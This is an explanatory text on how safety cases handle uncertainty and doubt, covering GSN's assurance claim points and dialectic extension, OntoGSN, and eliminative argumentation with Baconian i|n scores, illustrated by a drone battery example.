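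The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Observing the classifier more would narrow the 0.005 to 0.055 range, but it would not add kangaroos to a model that has only cars and pedestrians. For that, Gansch and Adee recommend studying the places where the car will drive in more depth and then extending the model, as well as watching for surprises after release. Backup systems such as overlapping sensors help less against ontological uncertainty, because designers can only build in what they already know.

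Their first choice is to prevent uncertainty where possible, for example by simplifying the design or restricting where the system operates. The drone's manufacturer could forbid flights in any weather not covered by the tests. This would keep the drone out of ice even if nobody had considered that hazard.

The unknown state may not capture ontological uncertainty. The developers could estimate its probability by filming a few thousand road scenes and counting everything that is neither a car nor a pedestrian. The 0.1 would then be an ordinary parameter, and doubt about it would be epistemic. The network also has no node for low sun that blinds the camera, and an extra state in the list of objects does not supply one. Fauriat argues that no formal treatment can close this gap, because any treatment is itself a model that may leave something out. An analyst who thinks of low sun can add a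 node for it, but the larger network may have other omissions.

Larger networks also take a lot of work to build. A node that depends on five others with three states each needs a table with $3^5 = 243$ rows, and somebody has to find or guess the numbers in every row.

### What writers mean by "unknown unknowns"

Gansch and Adee call epistemic uncertainty the "known-unknown" of a model and ontological uncertainty the "unknown-unknown". Gohar and colleagues use the phrases the same way. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues cite Gansch and Adee but describe aleatory uncertainty as "known unknowns" and epistemic uncertainty as "unknown unknowns".

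The difference probably comes from combining two schemes. One of the mapping study's examples of epistemic uncertainty is an input sequence that the developers did not anticipate. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues took this example from an earlier survey by Duan and colleagues, who divided uncertainty only into aleatory and epistemic. An unanticipated input has to be epistemic in that scheme because it is not random variation. Once a third category covers what a model omits, the same input seems to belong there.

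Many engineers still use only two categories, aleatory and epistemic. Li and colleagues use them for structures, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses them for cars. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 as using theories to handle epistemic and aleatory uncertainty, and lists defeaters as a separate method. Two categories are enough for calculating a failure probability, because an engineer can't put a distribution on a factor that is missing from the equations.

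The three-way division is more useful for safety cases, and the terms below follow Gansch and Adee's definitions. Epistemic uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, and only ontological uncertainty involves unknown unknowns.

This choice affects what a reader can expect a notation to record. An author can easily write beside a goal that the tests only put an upper limit of 0.000998 on the chance of a flat battery. Under the mapping study's wording, that note would record an unknown unknown. Ice is much harder to record, because nobody can mention it in a diagram until somebody thinks of it. It then becomes a specific doubt that a reviewer can record as a defeater.

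In Gohar and colleagues' example of an ontological defeater, "an unforeseen phenomenon" makes a drone's detection system misidentify obstacles. That description could apply to any drone, and an engineer would not know where to start investigating it. A claim such as "we have tested the drone in every kind of weather it will meet" is more useful, because a reader who knows about ice can explain why it is false.

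### How new knowledge changes the kind of uncertainty

Once a customer reports ice on the wings, the manufacturer's ontological uncertainty about ice becomes epistemic. The engineers now know what to ask: how often do flights meet ice, and how often does the battery then run out? Suppose that weather records answer the first question with 1 flight in 100, and the manufacturer makes 20 test flights in ice without a flat battery. The 95 per cent upper bound for flights in ice is then

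$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$$

Ice could therefore add as much as $0.01 \times 0.14 = 0.0014$ to the chance of a flat battery on any one flight. That alone is more than 1 in 1,000, so the tests no longer support the claim. The manufacturer knows more than it did before, and every new test went well, but its safety case now states more uncertainty. Anyone who judged safety cases by the size of their stated uncertainty would have preferred the earlier version, which did not consider ice.

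Aleatory uncertainty can become epistemic too. Headwinds might cause much of the variation in the drone's energy use. If the manufacturer leaves wind out of its model, the wind's effect is part of the random spread, which has a standard deviation of 12.5. Adding wind to the model might reduce the remaining standard deviation to 7.5. (This assumes that the wind's effect is independent of the remaining variation and has a standard deviation of 10, since $\sqrt{10^2+7.5^2}=12.5$.) An operator can then look up the wind for a particular day in a forecast.

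Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, therefore make the distinction depend on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Li and colleagues instead describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure itself, which no amount of data can reduce. Their description works well enough once everyone agrees on a model, but it does not explain how adding wind to the model can reduce aleatory uncertainty.

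Calling something aleatory can also discourage people from investigating its causes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives brake failure as an example of inherently unpredictable randomness, but a mechanic who measures the brake pads can predict some of those failures. A safety case that treats them all as chance might leave out a useful inspection.

### How doubt about a model becomes doubt about the argument

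Argument uncertainty often starts with aleatory, epistemic or ontological uncertainty, but it can also arise without them, for instance when an author argues in a circle.

A safety argument is weak if it ignores variation in energy use. For example, an average flight needing 60 per cent of a charge doesn't show that the battery is large enough, because flights that use much more than average could still run out of power.

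An epistemic gap weakens the argument if the claim is more precise than the evidence allows. The 3,000 flights support "below 1 in 1,000", but not "below 1 in 10,000", let alone "the battery never runs out".

Ontological uncertainty is a problem wherever the argument depends on something being complete, such as a list of hazards or a set of test conditions. In the case of ice, the inference from test flights to customers' flights is wrong, and perhaps no reader of the argument could say why.

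Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe the result as a gap between two failure rates. The estimated rate is the number of failures in a sample of tests divided by the size of the sample, so each test counts equally. The actual rate gives each situation the weight it has in use:

$$\lambda=\sum_i P(i)\,F(i)$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability of meeting situation $i$, and $F(i)$ is 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. For a system in open surroundings, such as a car in city traffic, nobody knows $P(i)$ exactly. In the ice example the estimated rate is $0/3000 = 0$, while the actual rate is at least 0.005. Burton and Herd call the lack of knowledge about this gap "assurance uncertainty", and think that closing it usually takes a combination of statistics and reasoned argument.

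To judge how serious the uncertainty is, they use four levels from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples here apply the levels to the drone:

- **Level 1** is randomness, measured by its variance. Some flights need more energy than others.
- **Level 2** is the strength of belief that the evidence justifies, for which a confidence interval is one measure. The bound of 0.000998 belongs here.
- **Level 3** is how complete and relevant the evidence is. The 3,000 flights may not have included enough kinds of weather.
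- **Level 4** is knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work. It may be wrong to treat every flight as having the same chance of a flat battery.

Numbers are most useful at the first two levels, and by the fourth people have to rely mainly on judgement. Burton and Herd treat severe uncertainty or ignorance at level 4 as ontological uncertainty. They argue that an argument deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels, so a narrower interval at level 2 cannot make up for a weakness at level 3 or 4. Even if the drone's manufacturer flew another 27,000 tests in the same mild weather and lowered its bound to 1 in 10,000, the argument would be just as wrong about ice.

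*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) suggests that engineers can restate assurance uncertainty as residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safety measures. This is convenient where a regulator asks only whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but one can be high while the other is low. A drone that is known to run out of power on 1 flight in 100 has a high residual risk and little assurance uncertainty. An untested drone may have a low residual risk and high assurance uncertainty, and its manufacturer should start by testing it rather than fitting a bigger battery.

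## How does standard GSN show a doubt or a challenge?

Core GSN has almost no way to show that anyone doubts an argument. An author can put a hollow diamond under a goal to mark it as undeveloped, which shows that support is missing but not why. Some older diagrams also attach a "problem" box to a goal to record facts, such as trial failures, that contradict an earlier prediction. Only colour or shading distinguishes this box from an ordinary goal, and SCSC now discourages its use.

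Version 3 of the GSN standard, published in May 2021, added two extensions that deal with doubt. Assurance claim points link the diagram to a separate argument about why the reader should trust the diagram. The dialectic extension lets a critic draw objections in the diagram itself.

### Assurance claim points

Hawkins and colleagues introduced the assurance claim point in their 2011 paper. They thought safety case authors were mixing two arguments in one diagram, one that the system is safe and another that the evidence and reasoning deserve to be believed. Authors tended to include anything with "any possible bearing on the safety of the system", which made the arguments so long and rambling that both authors and reviewers overlooked weaknesses.

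Hawkins and colleagues proposed separating the safety argument from the confidence argument. The safety argument would contain only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards, while claims about how people produced the evidence would go in the confidence argument. For the drone, "the battery stores enough energy to fly home against a headwind" belongs in the safety argument, and "technicians calibrated the battery gauges before the tests" belongs in the confidence argument.

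An assurance claim point connects the two arguments. It is a solid black square with a label such as "ACP1", and the label leads to the matching confidence argument, which may be a goal in the same diagram, a separate module or a paragraph of text. The meaning of the square depends on where the author puts it:

- On a SupportedBy arrow, it leads to reasons for thinking that the support is sufficient.
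- On an InContextOf arrow, it leads to reasons for thinking that the context or assumption is appropriate.
- On a solution or context node, it leads to reasons for trusting the document that the node refers to.

Hawkins and colleagues put squares only on arrows, so a single square had to cover both whether a document was relevant and whether it was trustworthy. SCSC separated these questions, which can have different answers. For example, a test report can be accurate but irrelevant.

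In the pattern that Hawkins and colleagues suggest for a confidence argument, the author argues that there is good reason to believe the step in question, that the team has identified the assurance deficits, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. To show that a deficit is acceptable, the author must establish that counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or that the safety argument has low sensitivity to the deficit, meaning that little would change if the doubt turned out to be justified.

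### The insulin pump example

SCSC illustrates the method with an example adapted from the 2011 paper, about an imaginary insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and one of its context nodes refers to the pump's design documentation. A square on that node leads to an argument that the documentation is trustworthy. A square on the arrow to the node leads to an argument that it is the appropriate documentation for the pump patients will use. The table shows how the example deals with one deficit under each square.

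| Deficit | Why counter-evidence is unlikely | Why sensitivity is low |
|---|---|---|
| The word processor may have corrupted the design document | Nobody has reported such faults in the word processor | Tests and analysis of the finished pump would reveal the error |
| A patient may have altered the pump, so that it no longer matches the document | Patients are generally responsible, and nobody has reported tampering | The pump's own checks would probably detect the change |

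The reasons in the right-hand column are much stronger. An absence of reports is weak evidence unless somebody would have noticed and reported the problem, and a patient who tampers with a pump has a motive to keep quiet. Greenwell and colleagues would call it a fallacy to rely on the lack of reports without saying whether anyone had looked. But the pattern requires only one of the two reasons, so an author could accept the risk of tampering because nobody has reported any.

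Low sensitivity can be misleading too. If the testers took their expected results from the corrupted document, a pump built from the same document might pass every test. To catch this kind of problem, Hawkins and colleagues want the overall confidence argument to examine whether apparently separate lines of argument share a deficit.

The method also takes a lot of work. The top of SCSC's pump diagram has only one goal, one strategy and four context nodes, but it needs nine squares. Hawkins and colleagues concede that a large safety case may have too many steps for each to get its own confidence argument. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a companion to the standard, recommends concentrating on steps that are critical, unusual or hard to justify. That is sensible, but it makes an arrow without a square ambiguous, because the author may have thought the step was obvious or may not have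 considered it.

For the drone, a square on the arrow from the goal to the test log would lead to an argument that the log is suitable evidence for the claim. Suppose the author lists the lack of cold-weather flights as a deficit. They can't argue that counter-evidence is unlikely, because batteries hold less usable charge in the cold, or that sensitivity is low, because the log is the only evidence. The manufacturer therefore has to fly winter tests or narrow its claim.

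This is a useful result, but the diagram may never show it. The pattern has boxes for the reasons why a deficit is acceptable, but none for the conclusion that it isn't. An author who couldn't show that the deficit was acceptable would have to leave a goal undeveloped, or might quietly remove the square.

A square on the log itself would cover the possibility of a miscalibrated gauge. The operator's log of flat batteries is harder to place because it is evidence against the goal, and the standard does not provide for a square on a goal. It could enter a confidence argument only indirectly, as the reason the author can no longer claim that counter-evidence is unlikely. Assurance claim points are designed for gaps in knowledge and work less well for contrary facts already found.

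### The dialectic extension

In the dialectic extension, a critic can raise an objection with either of two existing GSN nodes, a goal that states a counter-claim or a solution that refers to counter-evidence. A dashed arrow with an open head, called Challenges, runs from the objection to its target. The target can be any node or any arrow, including another Challenges arrow. A large cross over a node or arrow marks it as defeated.

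A counter-claim needs an argument and evidence, like any other claim. Until it has them, SCSC regards the challenge as incomplete and the target as only in doubt. The text of the counter-claim must also make the objection clear. The drone's manufacturer could investigate "the test flights do not represent winter flights", but could do little with "the argument is insufficient".

The three drone defeaters could look like this:

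| Defeater | What the critic draws | Target of the dashed arrow, which gets the cross |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's log | A solution, "Operator's log of 1,000 flights with 5 flat batteries" | The manufacturer's goal |
| Miscalibrated gauge | A goal, "The gauges on the test drones read too high", supported by a calibration report | The solution that refers to the test log |
| Tests only in mild weather | A goal, "The test flights do not represent winter flights", supported by weather records | The SupportedBy arrow from the goal to the test log |

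A cross marks each of the three kinds of defeater. It goes on the claim for a rebutting defeater, on the evidence for an undermining defeater, and on the link between them for an undercutting defeater.

Critics can easily challenge the wrong element. SCSC warns in particular against challenging evidence that is valid in itself when the objection is to how the author has used it. If the critic directed the weather objection at the test log, engineers might spend a week checking an accurate log.

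### Challenging an inference from several goals

Suppose the manufacturer claims "the drone is acceptably safe to fly over farmland" and supports this with one goal about the battery and another about the motors. A critic accepts both goals but points out that neither covers the loss of radio contact. The critic's objection is that the two goals together are not enough to support the claim. Each arrow is fine by itself, because the battery and the motors are both relevant.

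GSN treats the two SupportedBy arrows as one indivisible inference, but a Challenges arrow can't point to both. The critic therefore has to insert a strategy between the top goal and the other two, such as "Argument over causes of a crash", and challenge that. The strategy describes the whole inference, so a cross on it means the whole inference has failed. For the same reason, SCSC advises authors to put an assurance claim point above a strategy rather than on one of the arrows below it.

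This rule avoids ambiguity, but a critic may have to edit an argument before objecting to it. If the goal rests directly on two solutions, the critic would also have to add goals that state what the evidence shows, because a strategy can't lead to a solution.

### "Rebut" and "undercut" in the standard

The GSN standard uses "rebut" and "undercut" in two incompatible ways. Its advice on reviewing arguments follows the usual meanings. For instance, a car's speed of 80 mph seems to show that the driver is breaking the speed limit. Learning that the car is on a private road undercuts this inference without casting doubt on the speed.

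In the advice on the dialectic extension, the name for a challenge depends on the type of node the critic uses. A challenge from a goal "rebuts" its target, and a challenge from a solution "undercuts" it, whatever the target is. In the drone diagram, the operator's log would undercut the manufacturer's claim, and the weather objection would rebut the inference. This reverses the usual terms, in which the log would rebut the claim and the weather objection would undercut the inference. A critic could turn the same objection into a rebuttal by placing the operator's log under a new goal, "The chance of a flat battery is above 1 in 1,000".

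SCSC acknowledges the inconsistency in two footnotes and says the next version will resolve it. The *Assurance Case Guidance*, which came out three months after the standard, already uses the usual meanings and mentions undermining as another kind of challenge.

More than five years later, no version 4 seems to have appeared. Adelard's *Goal structuring notation* describes version 3 as the latest. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), the online documentation for a machine-readable form of the standard, still listed version 3 as its source after a revision in January 2026. Until a new version comes out, the safest way to identify the kind of defeater in a GSN diagram is to ignore the labels and see where the dashed arrow points.

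Not every drawing tool supports both extensions. Adelard says its own tool, ASCE, fully supports version 3. The *Standard support* page for gsn2x, a free tool, lists full support for assurance claim points but describes the dialectic extension as "not planned". However, another page about the tool, *Syntax in YAML*, lists counter-goals and counter-solutions, so this may have changed.

### Answering a challenge

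Since a challenge is made of ordinary nodes and an arrow, anyone can challenge it in turn. Suppose an engineer finds temperature records showing that several hundred test flights took place below freezing. The engineer draws these records as a solution, with a dashed arrow to the critic's goal about winter flights. That goal and its own dashed arrow then get crosses, and the cross on the manufacturer's SupportedBy arrow disappears.

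The engineer might instead accept that the tests do not represent winter flights, but show that the manufacturer has limited its claim to summer use. The engineer then challenges the critic's dashed arrow, and only that arrow gets a cross, because the critic's statement is still true.

The *Assurance Case Guidance* has a similar example about security. The author claims that the team has identified all threats, and a critic points out a threat missing from the register. The author replies that this threat is unrealistic where the system operates, which defeats the challenge. But the reply supports only a narrower claim, that the team has identified all *realistic* threats, so a careful author would also change the goal.

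With these symbols, a GSN diagram can distinguish three situations that looked the same in the bare drone argument. If a reviewer asked about freezing weather and got a good answer, the diagram can show the objection with a cross on it. If there was no answer and a manager approved the drone anyway, the diagram can show the objection as undefeated, with no cross. If nobody asked, the diagram contains no objection.

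SCSC says that a defeater left in a finished diagram "may represent residual doubts that have been accepted", but it may also represent unfinished work. GSN has no symbol to mark a doubt as accepted, and no set place for the manager's name or reasons.

The meaning of a cross also depends on the team's procedure. In SCSC's worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, and the target keeps its cross until someone defeats the challenge. SCSC allows other teams to treat a new challenge as an open doubt and decide later whether it succeeds. A cross in their diagrams would mean that the team agrees with the objection, not just that someone has raised it.

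Reviewers often begin with a question, such as whether any test took place below freezing. The extension has no symbol for a question, so the reviewer has to turn it into a statement, such as "the manufacturer has not shown that it tested the drone below freezing". The *Assurance Case Guidance* mentions earlier work on reviewing safety arguments that had separate moves for a question, a challenge, a counter-argument and a demand for a resolution, all of which GSN represents with the same dashed arrow.

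SCSC also lets authors choose whether to keep settled challenges in the final diagram, hide them in a separate layer, move them to a side argument or leave them in an earlier version. Hiding them makes the main argument easier to read, but a reader who receives only a version without them can't tell whether anyone ever raised the question of cold weather.

There is also no obvious point at which to stop objecting. SCSC notes that reviewers can always, in theory, undercut an inductive argument, and tells them to use judgement so that they do not end up demanding a deductive one. The *Assurance Case Guidance* suggests applying a fixed set of guidewords to every part of the argument and stopping at the end of the list. This gives reviewers a clear finishing point, but it shows that they have done enough only if the list is complete; for example, the list will not reveal the problem with ice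 if none of its guidewords prompts them to think about the weather.

### How far does a defeat spread?

When a critic defeats one part of an argument, the goals above it may lose some or all of their support. SCSC leaves experts to judge which of those goals should also get a cross.

The arrows in a GSN diagram mean that the supporting goals are together sufficient for the goal above, not that they are necessary. If goals A and B support goal C and A is false, C could still be either true or false.

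In one of SCSC's examples, a critic defeats the strategy that connects a goal to its two supporting goals. The experts still consider the higher goal true, so it gets no cross, but it now has no support and the author will have to find some. In another example, a goal is supported by three others, which might concern the product, the process used to develop it and experience in the field. Counter-evidence defeats one of them. The experts decide that the higher goal is still valid but weaker, and that everything that depends on it is weaker too.

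Fixed rules would work poorly in cases like these. Suppose the claim about flying over farmland rests on the battery goal and another goal about a parachute that opens when the power fails. The operator's log defeats the battery goal. Whether the drone is still acceptably safe depends on how reliable the parachute is and how many people work in the fields below, and the arrows show neither.

SCSC accepts that the results may vary with the judgement applied, so two experts could put crosses in different places. GSN also has no symbol for a weakened goal, which looks the same as one with all its support intact. SCSC suggests that authors explain their decisions in the accompanying text, and expects them to redraw the argument more often than they leave it full of crosses.

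The standard has even less guidance on using the two extensions together. SCSC admits that version 3 does not clearly address how its new features interact, and says the next version should. An author worried about cold weather could write a confidence argument, draw a challenge or do both. A reasonable approach would be to use the confidence argument to explain why the tests are representative, and then let critics challenge that explanation.

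### OntoGSN

Software can do some of the checking if it has a formal description of what the symbols mean. Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, turned version 3 of the GSN standard into an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of thing in a field and how they may be related. They went through the whole standard three times, converting each sentence into statements that a computer can process. Sentences that describe GSN's parts became definitions, and those that impose conditions, often with words such as "must" or "should", became if-then rules. The ontology has 468 formal statements and 58 rules. The extension for confidence arguments accounts for 34 of the statements and the dialectic extension for 42.

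An engineer who loads an assurance case into OntoGSN can ask questions such as these:

- Which goals or strategies does a particular defeater challenge?
- Which solutions are in doubt?
- Which of the lowest goals have no solution?
- Which solutions are more than 180 days old?
- Which solutions have a confidence argument that mentions a particular topic?

In a case with hundreds of nodes, someone checking by eye could easily miss one. The question about age is especially helpful for doubts that come back. If the drone's manufacturer changes its battery supplier, an engineer can find all the older evidence and check whether it still applies.

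OntoGSN also has separate flags for "in doubt", which prompts the author to check a node, and "defeated", which requires the author to revise the connected parts. The GSN standard has a symbol only for "defeated". A team that uses both flags can distinguish objections it has not yet considered from those it has accepted as correct.

If an author marks an assumption as not true, OntoGSN's rules automatically mark any goal that depends on it as not true. Marking the assumption as true does not affect the goal. This makes sense because a true assumption is not enough to establish a claim.

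But a false assumption does not refute a claim either. Suppose the manufacturer had added the assumption "the test flights are representative of flights in service". The mild weather makes this false, so the rule would mark the claim about the battery as not true, even though only the argument for it has failed. A user would do better to read the mark as "not established" and let an engineer decide what it means for the rest of the case.

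Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues state that OntoGSN does not check whether the text in a node is grammatical or makes sense. Some of its queries only search for words. Their example finds defeaters about "jailbreaks" (attempts to get around an AI model's restrictions) by searching for that word, so it would miss a defeater that described the same attack in other terms. Likewise, a search for "cold" would miss the objection that the drone's test flights "do not represent winter flights".

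A search for goals without evidence would also miss the manufacturer's original claim, because that claim has a solution beneath it. OntoGSN can confirm that the test log exists and report its age, but somebody still has to read the log and consider the weather to discover that none of the flights encountered ice.

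## How do eliminative argumentation and other proposals add doubt to GSN?

In eliminative argumentation, an assurance case's author lists reasons to doubt each claim and then tries to remove them. Each reason removed increases confidence in the claim. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute from 2012, almost ten years before GSN gained its dialectic extension. That extension lets a critic object to an existing argument, whereas in eliminative argumentation the doubts come first and determine what the author has to argue.

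Eliminative argumentation is based on eliminative induction, which Goodenough and colleagues take from Francis Bacon by way of the twentieth-century philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Under this principle, a successful test counts as evidence only if somebody can name a doubt that it removes. Goodenough (2015) accordingly defines confidence as "absence of doubt" in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*.

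One reason for working this way is to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports a belief one already holds. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe, because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

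### From GSN to the confidence map

In 2012 Goodenough and colleagues still drew everything in ordinary GSN. They borrowed the assurance claim point from Hawkins and colleagues, but changed the argument behind it. Its top goal became "all defeaters for this point have been eliminated", with one goal beneath it for each of the three kinds of defeater. Since a GSN goal is something the author asserts, they had to state every doubt as its opposite. For example, the worry that testers might have misjudged which tests passed became the goal "Test oracle is reliable", where an oracle is the means of judging a test result.

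A year later Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, introduced the confidence map, which shows the doubt itself. It has these elements:

- A **claim** is a clear rectangle with a label that starts with C.
- **Evidence**, with the label Ev, refers to data, as a GSN solution does.
- An **inference rule** is a green rectangle with the label IR. It states the general principle that leads from the evidence, or from narrower claims, to the claim above.
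- A **defeater** is a red octagon with the label R, UM or UC, for rebutting, undermining or undercutting. The text of an undermining defeater starts with "But", and the text of the other two starts with "Unless".
- A **terminator** is a shaded circle at the end of a branch. It means that the author thinks no further doubt on that point is credible.

The map's tree structure, which runs from one broad claim down to evidence, comes from GSN. Apart from the defeaters, the biggest addition is the inference rule, which GSN leaves implicit in its arrows. Because the rule has its own box, a critic can attach an undercutting defeater to it without first inserting a strategy.

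Later users changed some details. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues describe a version that colours defeaters by kind: red for rebutting, yellow for undermining and orange for undercutting. Diemert and colleagues also use GSN's strategy, context and assumption nodes, and let a claim rest directly on narrower claims, which the original method did not allow. They replace the single terminator with several labels for the end of a branch. "OK" means the author accepts the evidence without further doubt, "Res" marks a residual doubt, "UNA" marks evidence that is not available yet, and "UND" marks an undeveloped part.

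### A confidence map for the drone

Suppose that the drone has just gone on sale, so there are no customers' logs yet. Suppose also that technicians checked the gauges on the test drones and found them accurate, and that nobody has looked into cold weather. The map could look like this, with each item resting on or attacking the one it is indented under:

- **C1.** The chance that this drone's battery runs out in flight is below 1 in 1,000.
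  - **R1.** Unless customers' batteries run out more often than that.
    - **Ev1.** Customers' flight logs. *(UNA)*
  - **R2.** Unless batteries ran out during the test flights.
    - **Ev2.** Log of 3,000 test flights without a flat battery.
      - **UM1.** But the battery gauges read too high.
        - **Ev3.** Calibration records for the gauges. *(OK)*
    - **IR1.** If no battery ran out in 3,000 test flights, the chance is below 1 in 1,000.
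      - **UC1.** Unless the run of 3,000 flights was luck. *(Res)*
      - **UC2.** Unless winter flights drain the battery faster than the test flights did. *(UND)*

(A full map would also have an inference rule for the customers' logs.)

UC1 is labelled "Res" because the manufacturer accepted the one-in-twenty chance that a drone with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 passes the tests, whereas UC2 is unfinished. GSN's dialectic extension has no symbols to distinguish an accepted doubt from an unfinished one. Diemert and colleagues use "Res" for doubts that the author considers acceptable without further argument, but the label by itself does not record who accepted the doubt or why.

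### What the i|n score means

If somebody has identified $n$ reasons to doubt a claim and eliminated $i$ of them, Goodenough and colleagues give the claim a Baconian probability of $i|n$, read as "i out of n". Their 2012 report writes it with a slash, which makes it look even more like a fraction.

The count includes only the defeaters at or nearest to the ends of the branches. In the example in *Eliminative Induction*, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The map has eight defeaters. Two are general: an expert review might find ambiguities, and users might make errors because of the markings. The other six are doubts about the evidence on those two points, for instance that the experts may have reviewed an old design or that the test users may not have been typical. Only these six are counted. Four have an answer, so the score is 4|6.

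The same method gives the drone's claim a score of 1|4, because only one of the four doubts counted, the one about the gauges, has been eliminated. R2 does not count because UM1, UC1 and UC2 replace it.

This counting rule corrects a weakness in the 2012 report. Its example is a program with four blocks of code and one test that runs three of them successfully. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. The report counts eight defeaters and eliminates four, including one for each of the three blocks that the test ran. But three of the remaining four are doubts about the test itself, such as whether its results belong to an older version of the program, and none of these has an answer. If any of them were true, the test would be no reason to trust the three blocks. Counting only the ends of the branches would lower the score from 4/8 to 1|5.

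The score is not a probability. A probability of zero means that the claim cannot be true, whereas 0|4 means only that nobody has yet dealt with any of the four doubts. A score of 2|4 also cannot be simplified to 1|2, because it leaves two doubts open rather than one.

Goodenough and colleagues use the four blocks to show how differently the two measures can behave. Suppose each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such an error. Before the test, the probability that the program has none is

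$$0.999^4\approx 0.996$$

and after three blocks have run successfully it is 0.999. The test hardly changes the probability because such errors were unlikely to begin with. Counting only the doubts about individual blocks, the Baconian score goes from 0/4 to 3/4. The authors prefer this because it shows what the test contributed.

If 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a defeater, another 15,000 do not improve the score, even though they would lower a statistical bound on the failure rate. An author who cares about the rate has to state it in the claim, as the drone's manufacturer did with "below 1 in 1,000".

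### Combining scores

To score a claim that rests on two others, Goodenough and colleagues pool the defeaters. If the narrower claims score $i|m$ and $j|n$, and the author has eliminated $k$ of $p$ new defeaters that apply only to the broader claim, the broader claim scores

$$(i+j+k)\,|\,(m+n+p)$$

provided that the narrower claims have no defeaters in common. The number $p$ is always at least 1, because somebody can always question the step that joins them.

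The claim that the drone is acceptably safe to fly over farmland rests on one claim about the battery and another about the motors. Suppose the battery claim scores 1|4 and the motor claim 3|5, and the one new doubt, still unanswered, is that neither covers a loss of radio contact. The safety claim then scores 4|10. If the gauge's accuracy is also one of the three doubts already answered about the motor tests, it should count only once, and the score is 3|9.

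Pooling ignores how the claims support each other. If the manufacturer adds a parachute and an argument that it will open, any unanswered doubts about the parachute are added to the list, so the claim about farmland has more open doubts even though the drone is safer. Goodenough and colleagues knew that independent lines of argument seem to give people more confidence, and in 2013 they were still working out how their approach could explain this.

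### Objections to counting doubts

The value of $n$ depends on how hard people looked for doubts. A manufacturer that considers only the gauges, and has them calibrated, scores 1|1, while the more careful manufacturer with the map above scores 1|4.

The score also depends on how the author divides up the argument. The program with four blocks has only two routes through it, and the test follows one of them. If the author argued by routes instead of blocks, the same test would give a score of 1/2 instead of 3/4, although one doubt remains either way. Goodenough and colleagues use this example themselves, and conclude that nobody should compare the scores of different arguments.

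Their main reply is that the remaining defeaters matter much more than $n$, because a team can read through them and decide which deserve more work. They also accept that people can always think of another doubt, so a team has to decide at some point that it has done enough.

This is a good reason to read the list of doubts instead of the score, but it does not fully answer the objection. The list also depends on how hard people looked for doubts, so the careless manufacturer has no residual doubts to list.

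Diemert and colleagues say more directly that listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the sub-claims fully support the top claim with the question of whether anyone has missed a doubt. The safety case's author then needs a further argument that a missed doubt is unlikely, for example because experienced people used a systematic method. For the drone, that argument would have to persuade a reader that the manufacturer had considered every kind of weather, but even a manufacturer that never thought of ice could make it in good faith.

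Another objection is that some doubts matter more than others. In the example about Harry's citizenship, Goodenough and colleagues point out that it is more likely that his parents were foreign than that he renounced his citizenship. They agree that a score should allow for how likely or important each defeater is, but in 2012 they left this for a future report. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats which defeaters to tackle first as a separate question, which implies that they don't all matter equally.

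The drone example shows a worse problem than unequal weights. The score counts a doubt that nobody has investigated the same as one that turns out to be justified. If the first customer's log shows 5 flat batteries in 1,000 flights, that is strong evidence against the manufacturer's claim, but the score stays at 1|4 because R1 was already on the list of doubts that nobody had eliminated.

Goodenough and colleagues want an author who cannot eliminate a defeater to fix the system or change the claim, so they would expect the manufacturer to do one or the other. But someone has to read the log to know that this is needed, because the score does not show it.

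### Partial evidence against a doubt

In the original method, a defeater is either eliminated or not. Evidence is often less conclusive than that, and some of it arrives only after the system is in use. Diemert and colleagues therefore let an inference rule assign a level of confidence (unknown, low, moderate or high) that a particular combination of evidence resolves a doubt.

Their simplest example is software that sorts data. The defeater is that the software contains a defect. A code inspection and a set of tests are available and acceptable, but a formal proof that the software is correct is not yet available. Under one rule, the inspection and the tests together give moderate confidence. Under a second, adding the proof gives high confidence. For now the author can claim only moderate confidence, but the diagram already shows what would raise it.

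A longer example concerns air traffic control. Each aircraft in a controlled area has a code that identifies it to the software. If two aircraft have the same code, a controller's screen could show one aircraft's altitude next to the other aircraft. A defeater is that an aircraft arriving from elsewhere may bring a code that is already in use. The answer is that the system detects duplicates and controllers resolve them in time. Part of the evidence for detection comes from simulations.

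But the simulations might not cover enough operating conditions. The argument includes two pieces of evidence against this doubt. The simulation scripts come from real operations, and an analysis shows that they cover the known hazardous situations. In the example, the analysis is not available, so the relevant rule allows low confidence at best. The rules further up then also prevent high confidence that the system detects duplicates, and therefore that arriving aircraft are not a problem.

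For the drone, the manufacturer could apply the scheme to the doubt about winter flights:

| Evidence available | Confidence that cold weather is not a problem |
|---|---|
| None | Unknown |
| Tests of the battery in a cold chamber | Low |
| Chamber tests and 300 winter flights without a flat battery | Moderate |
| Chamber tests and 3,000 such flights | High |

This describes the situation better than a score in which the doubt remains until it disappears. It also lets counter-evidence lower confidence. Diemert and colleagues suggest adding counter-evidence to the same part of the diagram, with a rule for how it affects the conclusion, so the customer's log could now change that conclusion.

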